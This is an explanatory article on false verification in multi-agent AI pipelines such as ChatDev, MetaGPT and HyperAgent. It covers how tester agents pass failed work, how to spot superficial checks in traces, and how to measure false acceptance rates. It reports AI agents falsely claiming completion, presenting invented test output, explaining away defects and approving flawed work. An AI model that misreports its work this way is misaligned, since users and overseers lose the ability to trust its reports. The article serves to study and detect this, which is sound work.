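# False verification in multi-agent AI pipelines: tester agents that certify failed tasks

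## What a tester agent is and what its verdict means

False verification occurs when one AI agent reports that another agent's failed work has succeeded. It is a problem in multi-agent pipelines, where agents with different roles pass work to one another, often in imitation of a human organisation such as a software company. Many of these pipelines have a tester agent, also called a verifier, reviewer or QA engineer, that decides whether the work is acceptable. Users who receive the result often have little other evidence of its quality.

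An agent here is a language model that works towards a goal over several steps. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent by its initial instructions, the running record of its conversation, and its means of acting on its surroundings, such as a tool for running code. Builders use several agents to break a large task into smaller ones, run parts of it in parallel, and keep irrelevant material out of each agent's record. The agents are often copies of one model with different instructions.

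The full record of a run, with every message, tool call and output, is its trace. Anthropic also calls it a "transcript" or "trajectory", and distinguishes it from the outcome, which is the state of the world when the run ends. An agent may write at the end of its transcript that it has booked a flight, but the outcome depends on whether the reservation exists in the database. OpenAI's *Trace grading* documentation says that traces help developers find out why an agent failed more than the final output alone does. But traces are long. Those that Cemri and colleagues first studied averaged over 15,000 lines each, so developers use an LLM judge, a language model that grades work or a trace by reading it.

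### How ChatDev tests a program

ChatDev, a simulated software company that Qian, Liu and colleagues presented in *ChatDev* (2023), is a well-documented example of a pipeline with a tester. A user types a short request, for instance for a game of Gomoku (five in a row), and the agents work through design, coding and testing. In the coding phase, they write the program and then complete whatever the first draft left open. The testing phase consists of code review, in which a reviewer agent reads the code without running it, and system testing, in which a tester agent works from what happens when the program runs.

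Two agents handle each subtask in a conversation, where one gives instructions and the other answers with a proposal or new code. In the testing phase, the programmer always works with either the reviewer or the tester. When the two agents agree, the one answering starts its reply with a predefined end marker, and the pipeline takes the text after the marker as the result of the subtask. The next phase receives only that result, not the conversation or any doubts raised in it.

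Qian and colleagues end a subtask when the agents agree, but also after two modifications that leave the code unchanged or after ten rounds of conversation. So a program can leave the testing phase without the tester and the programmer agreeing that it is good. The user gets a finished program in every case, and would have to open the trace to see why testing ended.

The tester's instructions, which Cemri and colleagues reprint, are broad. They include the customer's original request and describe the tester as someone who can use the software as intended, analyse its functional properties and design manual and automated tests. The tester and the programmer discussed a much narrower range of problems. In the analysis by Qian and colleagues, the most frequent error was a missing module, at 45.76%, followed by an undefined name and a failed import, at 15.25% each. About three quarters of the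 errors therefore came from code that referred to something missing. System testing raised the share of programs that compiled and ran from 81% to 88%, but it barely changed the measure of how closely the code resembled the request, which went from 0.798 to 0.802. *Think-on-Process*, a 2024 paper that builds on ChatDev, describes a similarly narrow role, in which testers compile the finished software in the environment provided and then assess whether the development process was a success.

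### MetaGPT's assembly line

*MetaGPT* (Hong, Zhuge and colleagues, 2023) organises the same kind of simulated software company as an assembly line, with the standard operating procedures of human software teams written into the agents' instructions. A Product Manager turns the request into a requirements document, and an Architect turns that into lists of files, data structures and interfaces. A Project Manager divides the design into tasks, an Engineer writes the code, and finally a QA Engineer writes test cases. The agents exchange documents and diagrams, whereas ChatDev's agents hold conversations. Each agent publishes its document to a shared pool, subscribes to the kinds of document relevant to its role, and starts work once it has received everything it depends on.

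Testing happens at two points on this line. The Engineer first writes and runs unit tests on its own code, before the QA Engineer sees it. (A unit test is a short program that calls one piece of the code and compares the result with an expected value.) If a test fails, the Engineer debugs and tries again, up to three times. Hong and colleagues added this loop because their first versions relied on review alone and missed errors. On seven software tasks, it cut the average number of manual corrections from 2.25 to 0.83. But this loop also has a limit, so code can leave it with tests still failing.

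Researchers still use pipelines of this type for comparison. Mieczkowski, Ku and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Efficiency of Language Agent Teams with Adaptive Task Graphs*, ran MetaGPT on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 as their example of a team with fixed roles. Another design, in *Evaluating Software Process Models for Multi-Agent Class-Level Code Generation* (2025), has a Tester instructed to design test cases that verify all requirements. Written tests help anyone deciding whether to trust the verdict, because a test file shows what was compared with what, whereas a verdict that two agents reach in conversation may be based on almost anything.

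### Surface criteria and task criteria

Hong and colleagues give a worked example that shows why the content of the tests matters. The user asks for an app "such that you can draw an image with it". One of the files MetaGPT wrote is a colour picker, and the QA Engineer wrote two tests for it. The first checks that the colour starts as black. The second sets the colour to white and checks that it reads back as white. Both could pass in an app with no canvas to draw on.

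"The colour starts as black" is a surface criterion, a property that is easy to check and that failed work can also have. "Dragging the mouse leaves a line on the canvas" is a task criterion, a property the work must have to meet the user's request. Hong and colleagues report that the finished app worked, and they print only one of its many code files, so this is not a case of false verification. But nobody could have told from these two tests whether the app worked.

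Some surface criteria are necessary for success. A program that does not start cannot draw, so a failed compile is strong evidence that the task has failed, but a successful compile is only weak evidence that it has been solved. Other surface criteria are unnecessary. Checks for TODO comments (notes that programmers leave for unfinished parts) are common, but a program can work with such a comment in it. Whether a criterion is a surface criterion also depends on the request. If a user asks an agent to repair a project that no longer compiles, then compiling is a task criterion.

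The same distinction applies to the scores that researchers publish. Qian and colleagues rated ChatDev's programs by the share without placeholder code, the share that compile and run, and the similarity between numerical representations of the request and the code. None of these measures establishes that a program does what the user asked. They list as a limitation that, in information management systems, the agents might retrieve fixed placeholder values instead of using an external database. Such a program could still compile and run. They reasonably chose these measures because writing test cases for whole programs with complex interfaces is often impractical, and they leave functionality and robustness to future research.

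Qian and colleagues and Hong and colleagues both report "executability", but they measure it differently. Qian and colleagues measure the share of programs that compile and run, which is 88% for ChatDev and 41% for MetaGPT. Hong and colleagues use a four-point human rating, from non-functional to flawless, on which MetaGPT scores 3.75 and ChatDev 2.25. The tasks and models also differed, so neither result refutes the other.

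### Four outcomes and two error rates

Showing that a tester was wrong requires the ground truth, which is the real outcome of the task, established independently of what any agent in the pipeline reports. For software, this often means running held-out tests that the agents doing the work never see. For example, Mieczkowski and colleagues had their teams extend a text-processing library, then ran a private test suite on the result. This kind of ground truth is only as good as the criteria behind it. Anthropic describes a flight-booking problem where Claude Opus 4.5 failed the evaluation as written because it found a loophole in the booking policy that served the user better than the expected answer.

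With the ground truth in hand, every verdict falls into one of four cells.

| | Tester passes the work | Tester rejects the work |
|---|---|---|
| **Task solved** | correct pass (A) | false rejection (B) |
| **Task failed** | false acceptance, i.e. false verification (C) | correct rejection (D) |

The false acceptance rate is the share of failed tasks that the tester passes, C / (C + D). The false rejection rate is the share of solved tasks that the tester fails, B / (A + B). Either rate alone is easy to reduce to zero, since a tester can avoid false acceptances by failing every task, or false rejections by passing every task.

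Neither rate directly answers the question a user has, which is how likely a task is to have failed given that the tester passed it. That also depends on how often the workers fail. If *f* is the share of tasks that fail, FAR the false acceptance rate and FRR the false rejection rate, then

share of passes that are false = *f* × FAR / (*f* × FAR + (1 − *f*) × (1 − FRR)).

Suppose a hypothetical tester with a false acceptance rate of 50% and a false rejection rate of 5% checks 100 tasks. If the workers solved 60 of them, it passes 57 solved tasks and 20 failed ones, so about 26% of its passes are false. If they solved only 20, the same tester passes 19 solved tasks and 40 failed ones, so about 68% of its passes are false. Cemri and colleagues measured similar worker failure rates, between 41% and 86.7%, on open-source pipelines running GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Newer models have probably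 lowered those rates, but a builder who moves a tester from easy jobs to hard ones should expect a larger share of its passes to be false.

The table has no cell for a tester that abstains, meaning it reaches no verdict, perhaps because the program needs a password the tester lacks. Abstentions need a separate count, because counting them as passes could hide failures and counting them as rejections would blame the worker for a check that never happened. Subtasks that end because they ran out of rounds also need a separate count.

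### Missing checks, wrong verdicts and false claims

"The verification failed" can mean several things. Sometimes there was no check, or only part of one, which Cemri and colleagues call "no or incomplete verification" in their taxonomy of failures (MAST). In their example, two agents had to find a pupil's forgotten quiz score, given the other eight scores and an overall mean of 70. The agents calculated as if there were ten quizzes and answered 130. The correct answer, with nine quizzes, is 60. Neither agent recounted the quizzes, which would have exposed the mistake.

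In other cases a check takes place but reaches the wrong verdict. Another problem in the same collection concerns a painter who has 12 rooms to paint at seven hours each and has finished five. One agent answered 14 hours, then reviewed step by step a second agent's solution, which gave the correct 49. It rated its confidence at 10 out of 10, announced a calculation error, and wrote down 49 as the corrected figure. It still kept 14 as its own final answer, so more checking of this kind would not have helped.

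Incomplete and incorrect verification are sometimes hard to tell apart. If a tester passes a game after compiling it, and the game is unplayable, the tester has both checked incompletely and reached a wrong verdict. Cemri and colleagues put two fairly similar chess programs under different headings. The distinction doesn't affect a count of false acceptances, since both kinds fall in cell C. It does affect the repair, because a missing check has to be added and a bad one replaced.

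A worker agent's false claim to have finished is different from a tester's false verdict, because the worker is reporting on its own work before any tester has given a verdict. In one trace from HyperAgent, a pipeline for repairing software, an editor agent falsely reported that it had successfully changed a function in the web framework Flask. Another agent then ran a test script that exposed the false claim. The script failed because the function did not recognise the new parameter.

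Such claims matter because testers and planners often rely on them. In another HyperAgent run, the agent responsible for running tests wrote that the output it had shown was just an example. The planner thanked it for running the test and carried on as if the tests had passed. A pipeline can also build this reliance into its rules. LATTE, the system that Mieczkowski and colleagues propose, has separate labels for "done" and "verified" subtasks. The worker marks its own subtask "done", and a lead agent orders verification only where it judges the risk or uncertainty to be high. But a dependent subtask becomes available as soon as the subtasks before it are "done", so other agents can start building on an unchecked claim.

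## How to recognise a superficial check in the record of a run

A trace contains the tester's verdict and what the tester did before giving it, so a reader can judge whether failed work would have passed the same check. Chess programs are good practice for this because the rules of chess are fixed and easy to look up. A program that breaks them has failed, even if the tester passed it.

Cemri and colleagues describe a chess program by ChatDev that passed review because it compiled, although it broke the rules of the game. They mention searching for leftover TODO comments as another superficial check. Neither check tests whether the program follows the rules of chess. Compiling establishes that the code is well formed, but a program that lets a bishop move like a rook can still compile. A search for TODO comments finds an unfinished function only if the programmer agent left a comment there.

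A simple way to judge a check is to imagine the worst program that would still pass it. In this case, an empty file would pass, because it compiles in Python and contains no TODO comments.

### Five tests that a program without rules would pass

The same exercise works on written tests. Cemri and colleagues print part of a MetaGPT run in which the agents also had to write a chess game. Each type of piece has a function called `valid_moves`, which should list the squares the piece can move to. Only the pawn's version contains any rules, and the versions for the rook, knight, bishop, queen and king return an empty list.

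The tester agent wrote five tests, and they cover exactly the five pieces that have no rules. Each test makes a move and asserts that the result is `True`. The worst program that passes them all is very short:

```python
def move_piece(self, start, end):
    return True
```

This function doesn't move the piece. It accepts a rook that jumps over a pawn, a king that crosses the whole board, and a move from an empty square.

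Cemri and colleagues do not print the real `move_piece`, but the rest of the code limits what it could do. If it uses `valid_moves`, it gets an empty list for every piece in the tests and rejects all five moves, so all five tests fail. "5 passed" at the end of this trace would therefore be a bad sign for the program, because it would mean that `move_piece` probably doesn't use `valid_moves`, unless it has move rules of its own.

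The moves may also be illegal. The paper leaves out the fixture, the code that sets up the board before each test. If the fixture uses the standard opening position, the knight can jump over other pieces, but the rook, bishop, queen and king are blocked by their own side's pieces. A correct chess program would then fail four of the five tests, and the two-line function above would pass all of them. The moves could be legal on an emptier board.

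What the test file lacks is a negative test, meaning a test that the program passes by refusing something. The one below is an illustration, and its function names would have to match the program:

```python
def test_rook_cannot_jump_over_its_own_pawn():
    game = new_game()              # standard opening position
    assert game.move_piece("a1", "a3") is False
    assert game.piece_at("a1") == "white rook"

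def test_knight_can_jump_over_its_own_pawn():
    game = new_game()
    assert game.move_piece("b1", "c3") is True
    assert game.piece_at("c3") == "white knight"
```

The function that always returns `True` fails the rook test. The line about the rook's square catches a program that returns `False` but moves the piece anyway. The knight test is needed because a program that refuses every move would pass the rook test. Two tests are far from enough for chess, which also has rules about turns, check, castling and promotion, but these two would have distinguished a game with some working rules from one with none.

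A reader should also check whether anyone ran the tests. The coder in this trace is called Alice and has the role "SimpleCoder", as in a tutorial pipeline from MetaGPT's *MultiAgent 101*. In the tutorial, a coder writes a function, a tester writes five tests for it, and a reviewer makes one critical comment on the tests. None of the three agents has an action for running code. The reviewer's comment also changes nothing, because the coder starts work only on a user's request and the tester only on new code. Cemri and colleagues do not state whether they used the tutorial pipeline unmodified, and MetaGPT presents it as a lesson in connecting agents and does not claim that it produces good software. Still, a trace from this pipeline would contain a test file and a review of that file, which a hurried reader could easily mistake for a test result.

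### Output, units and confidence

Invented output can look exactly like the output of a real test. Real output appears in the trace as a tool's response to a particular command, whereas invented output appears inside an agent's message, with no command before it. In the HyperAgent run concerning matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts, the planner accepted output that was "just an example". Cemri and colleagues quote the exchange in their summary of the run, but the part of the log they print does not include it, so their account is the only evidence for the wording.

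Checking the arithmetic can also miss an error. In a problem about an aquarium, the agents had to work out a cost. The problem mentions 20 fish but gives no price for them, and the agents entered the 20 as 20 dollars. A tester could repeat the addition and get the same total. A reader can find the mistake by writing the unit beside each number and looking for it in the question, which contains "20 fish" but not "20 dollars". A tester that did this would have removed the 20 dollars from the sum or reported that the cost of the fish was unknown.

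The painter problem shows that a review can look thorough but mean little. An agent reviewed a correct answer of 49 hours and kept its own answer of 14. A reader can tell that the agent found no error because its "corrected" figure is also 49, and can confirm that figure by calculating (12 − 5) × 7. The agent's high confidence score is not further evidence, since the agent produced it in the same way as the rest of the text.

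### Cases from 2026

These traces come from models of 2024 and early 2025. Coding agents now almost always run tests. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), which examines how such agents check their work before submitting it, they ran tests in 99.7% of requests. A missing test run is therefore now a less useful sign of a superficial check on code, and the reader has to look more closely at what the tests could detect.

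One case in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) closely resembles the chess tests. GPT-5.6 Luna had to write a solver for finite element analysis, a method that calculates how a structure deforms by dividing it into small pieces. Luna's tests compared the solver's result with an expected displacement, but the tolerance, the difference allowed between the two, was larger than the displacement itself. As a hypothetical example, if the right answer is 0.001 and the tolerance is 0.01, an answer of zero passes. The solver passed Luna's tests and then failed all six of the benchmark's checks. Luna tested its own work, but a separate tester that ran the same file and read only the last line of output would also have passed the solver.

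A check can be superficial even when the agent did not write the tests. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) gave agents some public tests and kept others hidden. On a task about web page layout, Claude Fable 5.1 wrote an engine that passed every public test but got the size of floats wrong. (Floats are elements, such as pictures, that text flows around.) Only 2 public tests covered floats, compared with 22 hidden tests. "All tests passed" was true but weak evidence that the engine handled floats correctly. To judge such a result, the reader has to count the tests that cover the feature in question.

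*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) collects cases in which an agent told the user more than its work supported. In the cases below, the agent met a surface criterion or ran some test, then reported that the work was done or would succeed.

| What the agent had done | What the task required | What the check missed |
|---|---|---|
| Passed 225 tests and pushed a branch | An update to an existing pull request (a proposal to merge changes) | The pull request tracked a different branch, in the contributor's own copy of the repository |
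| Built the project without errors | A dropdown for domains | The changed component did not cover the required workflow |
| Passed its tests | The same indexes on new, rebuilt and recovered database tables | One kind of existing table could still lack its indexes |
| Run a test of startup | A program, OpenCode, that starts without hanging | The test did not use OpenCode's actual services |

The pull request is the most instructive of these cases. The 225 tests may have been excellent and the code may have been right, but the user had asked for a change in a particular place. No test of the code could establish that the change was there, but looking at the pull request would have shown whether it was.

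All these agents were reporting on their own work. In a 2026 example from Anthropic, a separate evaluator agent checked the work of a generator agent. Before its instructions were tuned, Claude, as the evaluator, would identify real problems in the work and then talk itself into approving it. *Multi-step SWE* describes similar behaviour in single agents, which often explained away evidence of a defect that appeared in their sessions. In such a trace the check itself may be adequate, and the failure appears in the text between the test output and the verdict.

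### Finding the check in a long trace

Traces can run to thousands of lines, so it is quicker to start from the verdict and work backwards to the last check before it. *BOBA* has explicit rules for this that are simple enough for a program to apply. A test run failed if its summary shows failures or errors, if it lists a failed test, or if a script stopped with an error. It passed if the summary shows passes and no failures, or if a script ended without an error. Anything else counts as unknown. An agent has claimed success if it reported success in any of its last three non-empty messages and did not hedge in the final one.

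The "unknown" label is the most useful part for auditing a tester, because it keeps unclear output from counting as a pass. The rules are only approximately reproducible. Under the original version, 61.3% of requests ended with a passing test run followed by a claim of success, compared with 56.3% under an independent re-implementation. The rules also don't assess content, so a script that prints a wrong number and ends normally counts as a pass, as would Luna's tests. A builder can use such rules to find runs where no passing test supports the claim of success, but somebody still has to read the tests in the other runs.

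### Signs of a superficial check

Each sign below is a reason to distrust a pass. A tester can avoid all of them and still be wrong.

- The tester names no requirement of the task. "The code is clean and runs well" could be written about any program. Sufficient evidence would pair every requirement with a check and its observed result. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) contains a verifier prompt that asks for this in a fixed form: a checklist where each requirement has a yes or no, the check that the verifier ran, and what the output showed. Covering every requirement is no guarantee, however. In *FeatureArc* (2026), where agents add features to software in stages, 45% of the stages whose checks covered all the acceptance criteria still failed the hidden tests.

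- The tester ran no command, or ran it on an earlier version. Reading the code can reveal defects, but it does not show what the program does. What the reader needs is a command and its output, with no change to the work afterwards. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, 15 of 249 failed submissions came from agents that had changed the code after testing it and not tested again. The command should also use the program as its user would. The prompt in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* tells the verifier to use the real command, web address or interface, because calling an internal function directly proves only that the verifier's own call works.

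- Only positive cases were tested. Chess needed an illegal move that the program had to refuse, next to a legal one that it had to accept. For a login page, the equivalent is a wrong password. For a numerical result, the tester should show that an answer of zero fails the test.

- The evidence is another agent's statement. For code, the tool's own output would have sufficed, as it did when a test script exposed the false claim about Flask. In a later study of IT operations with IBM Research, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) looked at agents that diagnose faults in running services, and found incorrect verification in nearly all the traces. They recommend that no agent should mark a fault as resolved without evidence from outside the model, such as a cleared alert, a metric back within its limits, or the actual state of Kubernetes, the system that runs the services.

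- The tester read an error as a pass. Sometimes an agent is right that a failing test has nothing to do with its change, but it has to show this with a baseline check, which means running the same test on the code as it was before. A test that failed before as well may be unrelated, whereas a test that used to pass points to the change. Agents in *FeatureArc* usually dismissed failing final tests without a baseline check. The opposite mistake also happens. In *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026), a fault in the researchers' own test software made 282 of the verifiers' tests crash on every program, including the reference implementation. A crash of this kind is an abstention, and the evidence needed is a repaired test that runs to the end.

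- The check covered a single moment. *Incident-Arena* (2026) includes a deliberately rigged task in which an outside process restored a database fault about once a second, so that no repair could last. In 11 of 17 runs the agent reported the fault as resolved, each time after one test write that had succeeded before the fault came back. On the normal version of the task, all 17 reports were correct. The rigged task says little about how often this happens in practice, but many real faults are intermittent. Repeated writes over several seconds would have exposed this one.

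- The tester records a defect and passes the work anyway. Either of two things would justify the pass: a repair followed by a new run of the check that found the defect, or a reason, taken from the user's request, why the defect does not matter. "Minor issue" is not such a reason unless the tester says which requirement it leaves intact.

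## How to measure how often failed work is certified

A trace can reveal that one check was superficial, but a builder also needs to know how often the tester passes failed work. That takes a collection of runs with known outcomes. The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect runs and establish each outcome without relying on any agent in the pipeline.
2. Make sure that enough of the runs failed, and in the ways that the workers really fail.
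3. Show the tester each run without its outcome, and record whether it passes the work, rejects it or abstains.
4. Calculate the false acceptance rate and the false rejection rate, each with an interval that shows how uncertain it is.

### Establishing the outcomes and choosing the failures

*DeployBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents install and run the software behind research papers, is a good model for determining whether a task succeeded. When the agent stops, a hidden program inspects the final state of the machine and runs the designated experiment again. To check that these programs did not reject good work, the benchmark's developers separately built a working installation for each task, and all 51 passed. An LLM later diagnoses why failed runs failed, but its diagnosis does not affect the success rate.

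Scoring programs can also be wrong. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) audited the programs that score 267 tasks from existing agent benchmarks. They ran each program on solutions they had built to be right or wrong, and repeated every run to see whether the verdict changed. They removed 45 tasks because of confirmed defects. In 35 of these, the program that read the test output counted skipped tests as passes. A builder who used that program as ground truth would record some failed tasks as solved, and so would count the tester's false acceptances of them as correct. Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, runs an "oracle" agent and a "cheating" agent as part of its review of new tasks. Builders can make a similar check with little effort by running their own scoring program on one known solution and one deliberate cheat.

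The false acceptance rate depends only on failed tasks, so a thousand runs with ten failures give a poor estimate of it. Yin and colleagues solved this by constructing failures. Their 222 remaining tasks come with 3,427 invalid solutions, including partial solutions, near misses and attacks that fabricate signs of success. A constructed failure is certain to be a failure, but it may be easier to detect than one in which the worker and the tester misunderstand the request in the same way. A test collection should therefore also contain real failures from the pipeline, with a separate rate for each kind. Adding failures does not distort the false acceptance rate, but it changes the share of passes that are false, so the builder should calculate that share using the failure rate in normal use.

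Hiding the outcome from the tester means removing scores, hidden test results and any file names that reveal it. The same applies to anyone who labels the traces. When Cemri and colleagues compared faults in traces with task outcomes, they did not tell their LLM annotator which runs had succeeded.

### A measured example

*How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (Zhang, Xu and Chen, 2026) reports the counts needed to calculate both error rates. Its agents served simulated customers of an online shop in τ²-bench, a benchmark that scores the outcome independently of what the agent claims. A verifier running on the same model as the agent then read at most the last eight messages, each cut to 300 characters, but could not look at the database. If its answer contained the word "INCOMPLETE", it counted as a rejection. Any other answer counted as a pass, even if it was unclear.

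| | Not rejected | Rejected | Never checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Solved (92 episodes)** | 76 | 16 | not reported separately |
| **Failed (137 episodes)** | 48 | 83 | 6 |

The verifier passed 48 of the 131 failed episodes it checked, a false acceptance rate of 37%. It rejected 16 of the 92 solved ones, a false rejection rate of 17%. The six episodes in the last column belong in neither rate because the agent did not finish them, so there was no claim to check.

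Zhang and colleagues also give a "false-pass rate" of 21%, which is 48 divided by all 229 episodes. This rate would fall if the workers improved, even if the verifier stayed the same. *E-valuator* (2025), a method for making verifiers statistically reliable, controls what it calls the "false alarm rate", the probability of flagging a successful run as unsuccessful. This is the false rejection rate, so a guarantee about it does not limit how much failed work gets through.

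The 95% interval from Wilson's method, a standard formula for proportions, is 29% to 45% for the false acceptance rate and 11% to 26% for the false rejection rate. These intervals are probably too narrow, because the formula assumes independent runs. The 229 episodes came from only 16 tasks, which six models attempted up to three times each, and attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together. A better method is to resample whole tasks. Each resample contains 16 tasks drawn at random, allowing repeats, with all the episodes of each, and the rate is recalculated from those episodes. The middle 95% of the rates from several thousand resamples forms the interval. Zhang and colleagues used this method for their main comparison of planning instructions.

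They also ran the verifier on a small set of airline tasks. It again rejected 61% of all failed episodes, but it rejected 7 of the 17 solved ones (41%) as well. The interval for that 41% is 22% to 64%, so the airline result may not be worse than the shop result. Still, it suggests that builders should measure the rates again before using a tester in a new domain.

### What a pass is worth

Suppose the workers solve 40 of 100 tasks, and the tester passes 95% of the solved tasks and 60% of the failed ones. It passes 38 solved tasks and 36 failed ones, so only 51% of the 74 tasks it passes were solved. If every task were released without testing, 40% would be solved.

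If the builder cuts the false acceptance rate from 60% to 10%, the tester passes 38 solved tasks and 6 failed ones, and 86% of its passes are correct. Eliminating the false rejections instead would barely help, because the tester would pass 40 solved tasks and 36 failed ones, and 53% of its passes would be correct.

The precision of these estimates depends on the number of failed runs tested. If the 60% came from 12 false acceptances in 20 failed runs, the 95% interval runs from 39% to 78%, and the share of passes that are true could be anywhere from 45% to 62%. With 120 out of 200, that share would be between 49% and 54%. Finding no false acceptances in 20 failed runs is also weak evidence of a low rate, because a tester with a true rate of 14% would produce that result about 5% of the time. Ruling out a rate above 1% with 95% confidence takes about 300 failed runs without a false acceptance.

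In the shop example, about 59% of all finished episodes had failed, compared with about 39% of those the verifier passed. The verifier stopped 83 failed episodes and withheld 16 solved ones, at a cost of less than one cent per episode. Ignoring that cost, the verifier is worth running if releasing a failed result does more than about a fifth as much harm as withholding a good one. Zhang and colleagues judge this with a formula that adds the value of extra successes to the losses avoided and subtracts the cost of computation. But it counts a solved episode as a success even when the verifier rejected it, so it leaves out the loss from wrongly withheld work. A builder who uses the formula should subtract that loss.

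*VerifierBench* reports both rates for current models, though for a different kind of tester. Each of 19 models wrote a program to check solutions to a task, and Yin and colleagues ran it on solutions the model had never seen. Programs by GPT-6 Astra, which had the best overall score, rejected 94.6% of the invalid solutions but accepted only 67.4% of the valid ones. In the example with 40 solved tasks, a tester with these rates would pass about 27 of them and at most 3 failed tasks. About nine in ten passes would be correct, but the tester would reject 13 solved tasks. All 19 models were better at rejecting invalid solutions than at accepting valid ones.

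This apparently good result for false verification is partly an artefact. In the records that Yin and colleagues examined in detail, 88% to 96% of the false rejections came from programs that rejected every solution to their task and so had no false acceptances on it. In one case, Astra wrote a list of permitted tools for a credit card task but left out a harmless look-up that the task allowed, so the program rejected all nine valid solutions.

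Evaluating a change to a tester also requires measuring both how often it accepts valid solutions and how often it accepts failed ones. When Yin and colleagues gave Astra more reasoning effort on one group of tasks, its programs accepted 63 more valid solutions, but they also made 128 new false acceptances and corrected only three old ones.

### What MAST counted

MAST is the founding study of failures in multi-agent pipelines. Its percentages are not error rates of testers, though they are easy to mistake for them. Cemri and colleagues began with 150 traces from five frameworks. Six experts, each working more than 20 hours, read the traces without a prepared list of faults, named the faults they saw, and regrouped the names until further traces added nothing new.

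Three annotators then labelled five traces independently, discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions. They did this three times with new traces. In the final rounds their agreement averaged 0.88 on Cohen's kappa, a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. This is high, but it covers few traces and comes after about ten hours of discussing disagreements, so other people who apply the definitions may agree less. The final list has 14 failure modes in three groups: faults in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and faults in verification.

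The full dataset has 1,642 traces from seven frameworks, too many for people to read, so OpenAI's o1 labelled them at an average cost of about $1.80 per trace. With a few worked examples in its prompt, o1 reached a kappa of 0.77 against the human labels. It found 77% of the faults that people had marked, and people had also marked 83% of the faults it reported. Without the examples, its kappa was 0.58.

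The verification group contains three of the 14 modes. Premature termination, where a run ends before the agents have met their objectives, accounts for 6.2%. No or incomplete verification accounts for 8.2%, and incorrect verification for 9.1%.

The 14 percentages add up to 100, and one run can have several labels, so the last figure, 9.1%, must be a share of all the failure labels. It doesn't measure how many failed tasks testers wrongly pass or how many runs contain a wrong verification. By contrast, in 400 runs on two open models, the annotator marked incorrect verification 169 times, or about 42 times per 100 runs. The number ranged from 12 per 100 for ChatDev on Qwen2.5-Coder to 69 per 100 for ChatDev on CodeLlama.

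Even a count per run would not be a false acceptance rate, because the labels describe faults in how the agents worked. The labels apply to both solved and failed runs, and to pipelines without a tester. A run can also terminate prematurely without a verdict.

Cemri and colleagues compared the labels with real outcomes for ChatDev and MetaGPT. The annotator found incorrect verification in 20% of ChatDev's successful runs and 25% of its failed ones, and in 16.7% of MetaGPT's successful runs and 27.8% of its failed ones. The steps between the published percentages imply that these were 2 of 10 successful runs and 5 of 20 failed ones for ChatDev, and 2 of 12 and 5 of 18 for MetaGPT. With so few runs, the differences could easily be due to chance. No or incomplete verification was more common in MetaGPT's successful runs (2 of 12) than in its failed ones (1 of 18).

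A careless check does no harm when the work is good. Cemri and colleagues similarly call verification faults non-fatal, meaning that a pipeline can complete some tasks despite flawed verification. The labels are therefore most useful to a builder for finding which part of a pipeline to repair. On the same 100 programming tasks with GPT-4o, for instance, MetaGPT had far fewer faults than ChatDev in design and coordination but 1.56 times as many in verification. Cemri and colleagues suggest that ChatDev had fewer verification faults because it has separate phases for review and testing.

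### The same labels on newer models

Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail Using IT-Bench and MAST*, applied the taxonomy to 310 traces of an agent that diagnoses faults in running computer services. They tested the agent with three models. Failed runs with Gemini 3 Flash, the strongest of the three, contained 2.6 different failure modes on average, compared with 5.3 for GPT-OSS-120B. Stronger models seem to fail for fewer reasons at once, and verification is often one of those reasons. With Gemini 3 Flash, incorrect verification was 52% more common in failed runs than in successful ones.

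Sebin and colleagues call incorrect verification the strongest predictor of failure across all three models, but they list it among the "fatal" flaws in one part of the article and among the recoverable ones in another. Cemri and colleagues reported in the December 2025 version of the analysis that this fault occurs in nearly every run. A fault that common cannot predict much, although a milder and a more serious form of it might. The analysis also does not report how many wrong diagnoses the agent declared right, so it gives no false acceptance rate. Because the agent was checking its own diagnosis, the results are only weak evidence about separate testers.

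### How often agents claim success on failed tasks

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) comes closer to the rate a builder needs because its denominator is failed runs. It measures "false success", where an agent claims to have completed a task but the state of the environment shows otherwise. The study covers workers' claims, not testers' verdicts, so it describes the false reports a tester has to deal with.

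One part of the study uses AppWorld, a set of simulated apps for email, payments, music and shopping. At the end of a run, the agent writes "success" or "fail" into a database, and programmed tests independently check what it changed in the apps. Among the 1,879 failed runs where the agent recorded a status, it wrote "success" in 1,425 (75.8%). The share ranged from 67% for Llama 3 to 89% for DeepSeek Coder. All four models are old; the newest is GPT-4o.

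The 75.8% depends on which runs Advani excluded. Advani left out two agent designs because they wrote "success" every time they finished, so their status carried no information. The figure also omits 1,042 runs of the remaining two designs that stopped without writing any status. If these count as failures without a claim, the share of failures with a false claim drops to 49%. For a user who has just read "success", the share of success claims that are false matters more. The remaining two designs claimed success 2,014 times, and about 71% of those claims were false.

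The other part covers 9,876 τ²-bench runs by eight newer model families, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Advani sorted the 1,730 failures by phrases in the agent's last message, such as "has been processed" or "I'm unable to". A person who labelled 200 of them agreed with the sorting 91.5% of the time. The agent falsely claimed success in 616 failures (36%) and admitted failure in 753, and the rest were ambiguous. The share of false claims ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which often reasoned about why an action should have worked without checking that it had. A range of "13% to 89% by model" therefore combines results from two benchmarks and two generations of models.

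The agents solved 82% of the τ²-bench tasks, so their claims of success were far more reliable than those in AppWorld. They claimed success in a third of the runs they failed, but if they also claimed it in every run they solved, only about 7% of all their success claims were false.

False claims made up 3% of failures in τ²-bench's telecom domain, compared with 45% to 48% in the airline and retail domains. In telecom, the simulated customer could check the state of the device, which may have kept the agent from making false claims. Advani treats this as a hypothesis, since only one domain allowed such a check and it had just 15 false claims.

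### Using an LLM judge as the measuring instrument

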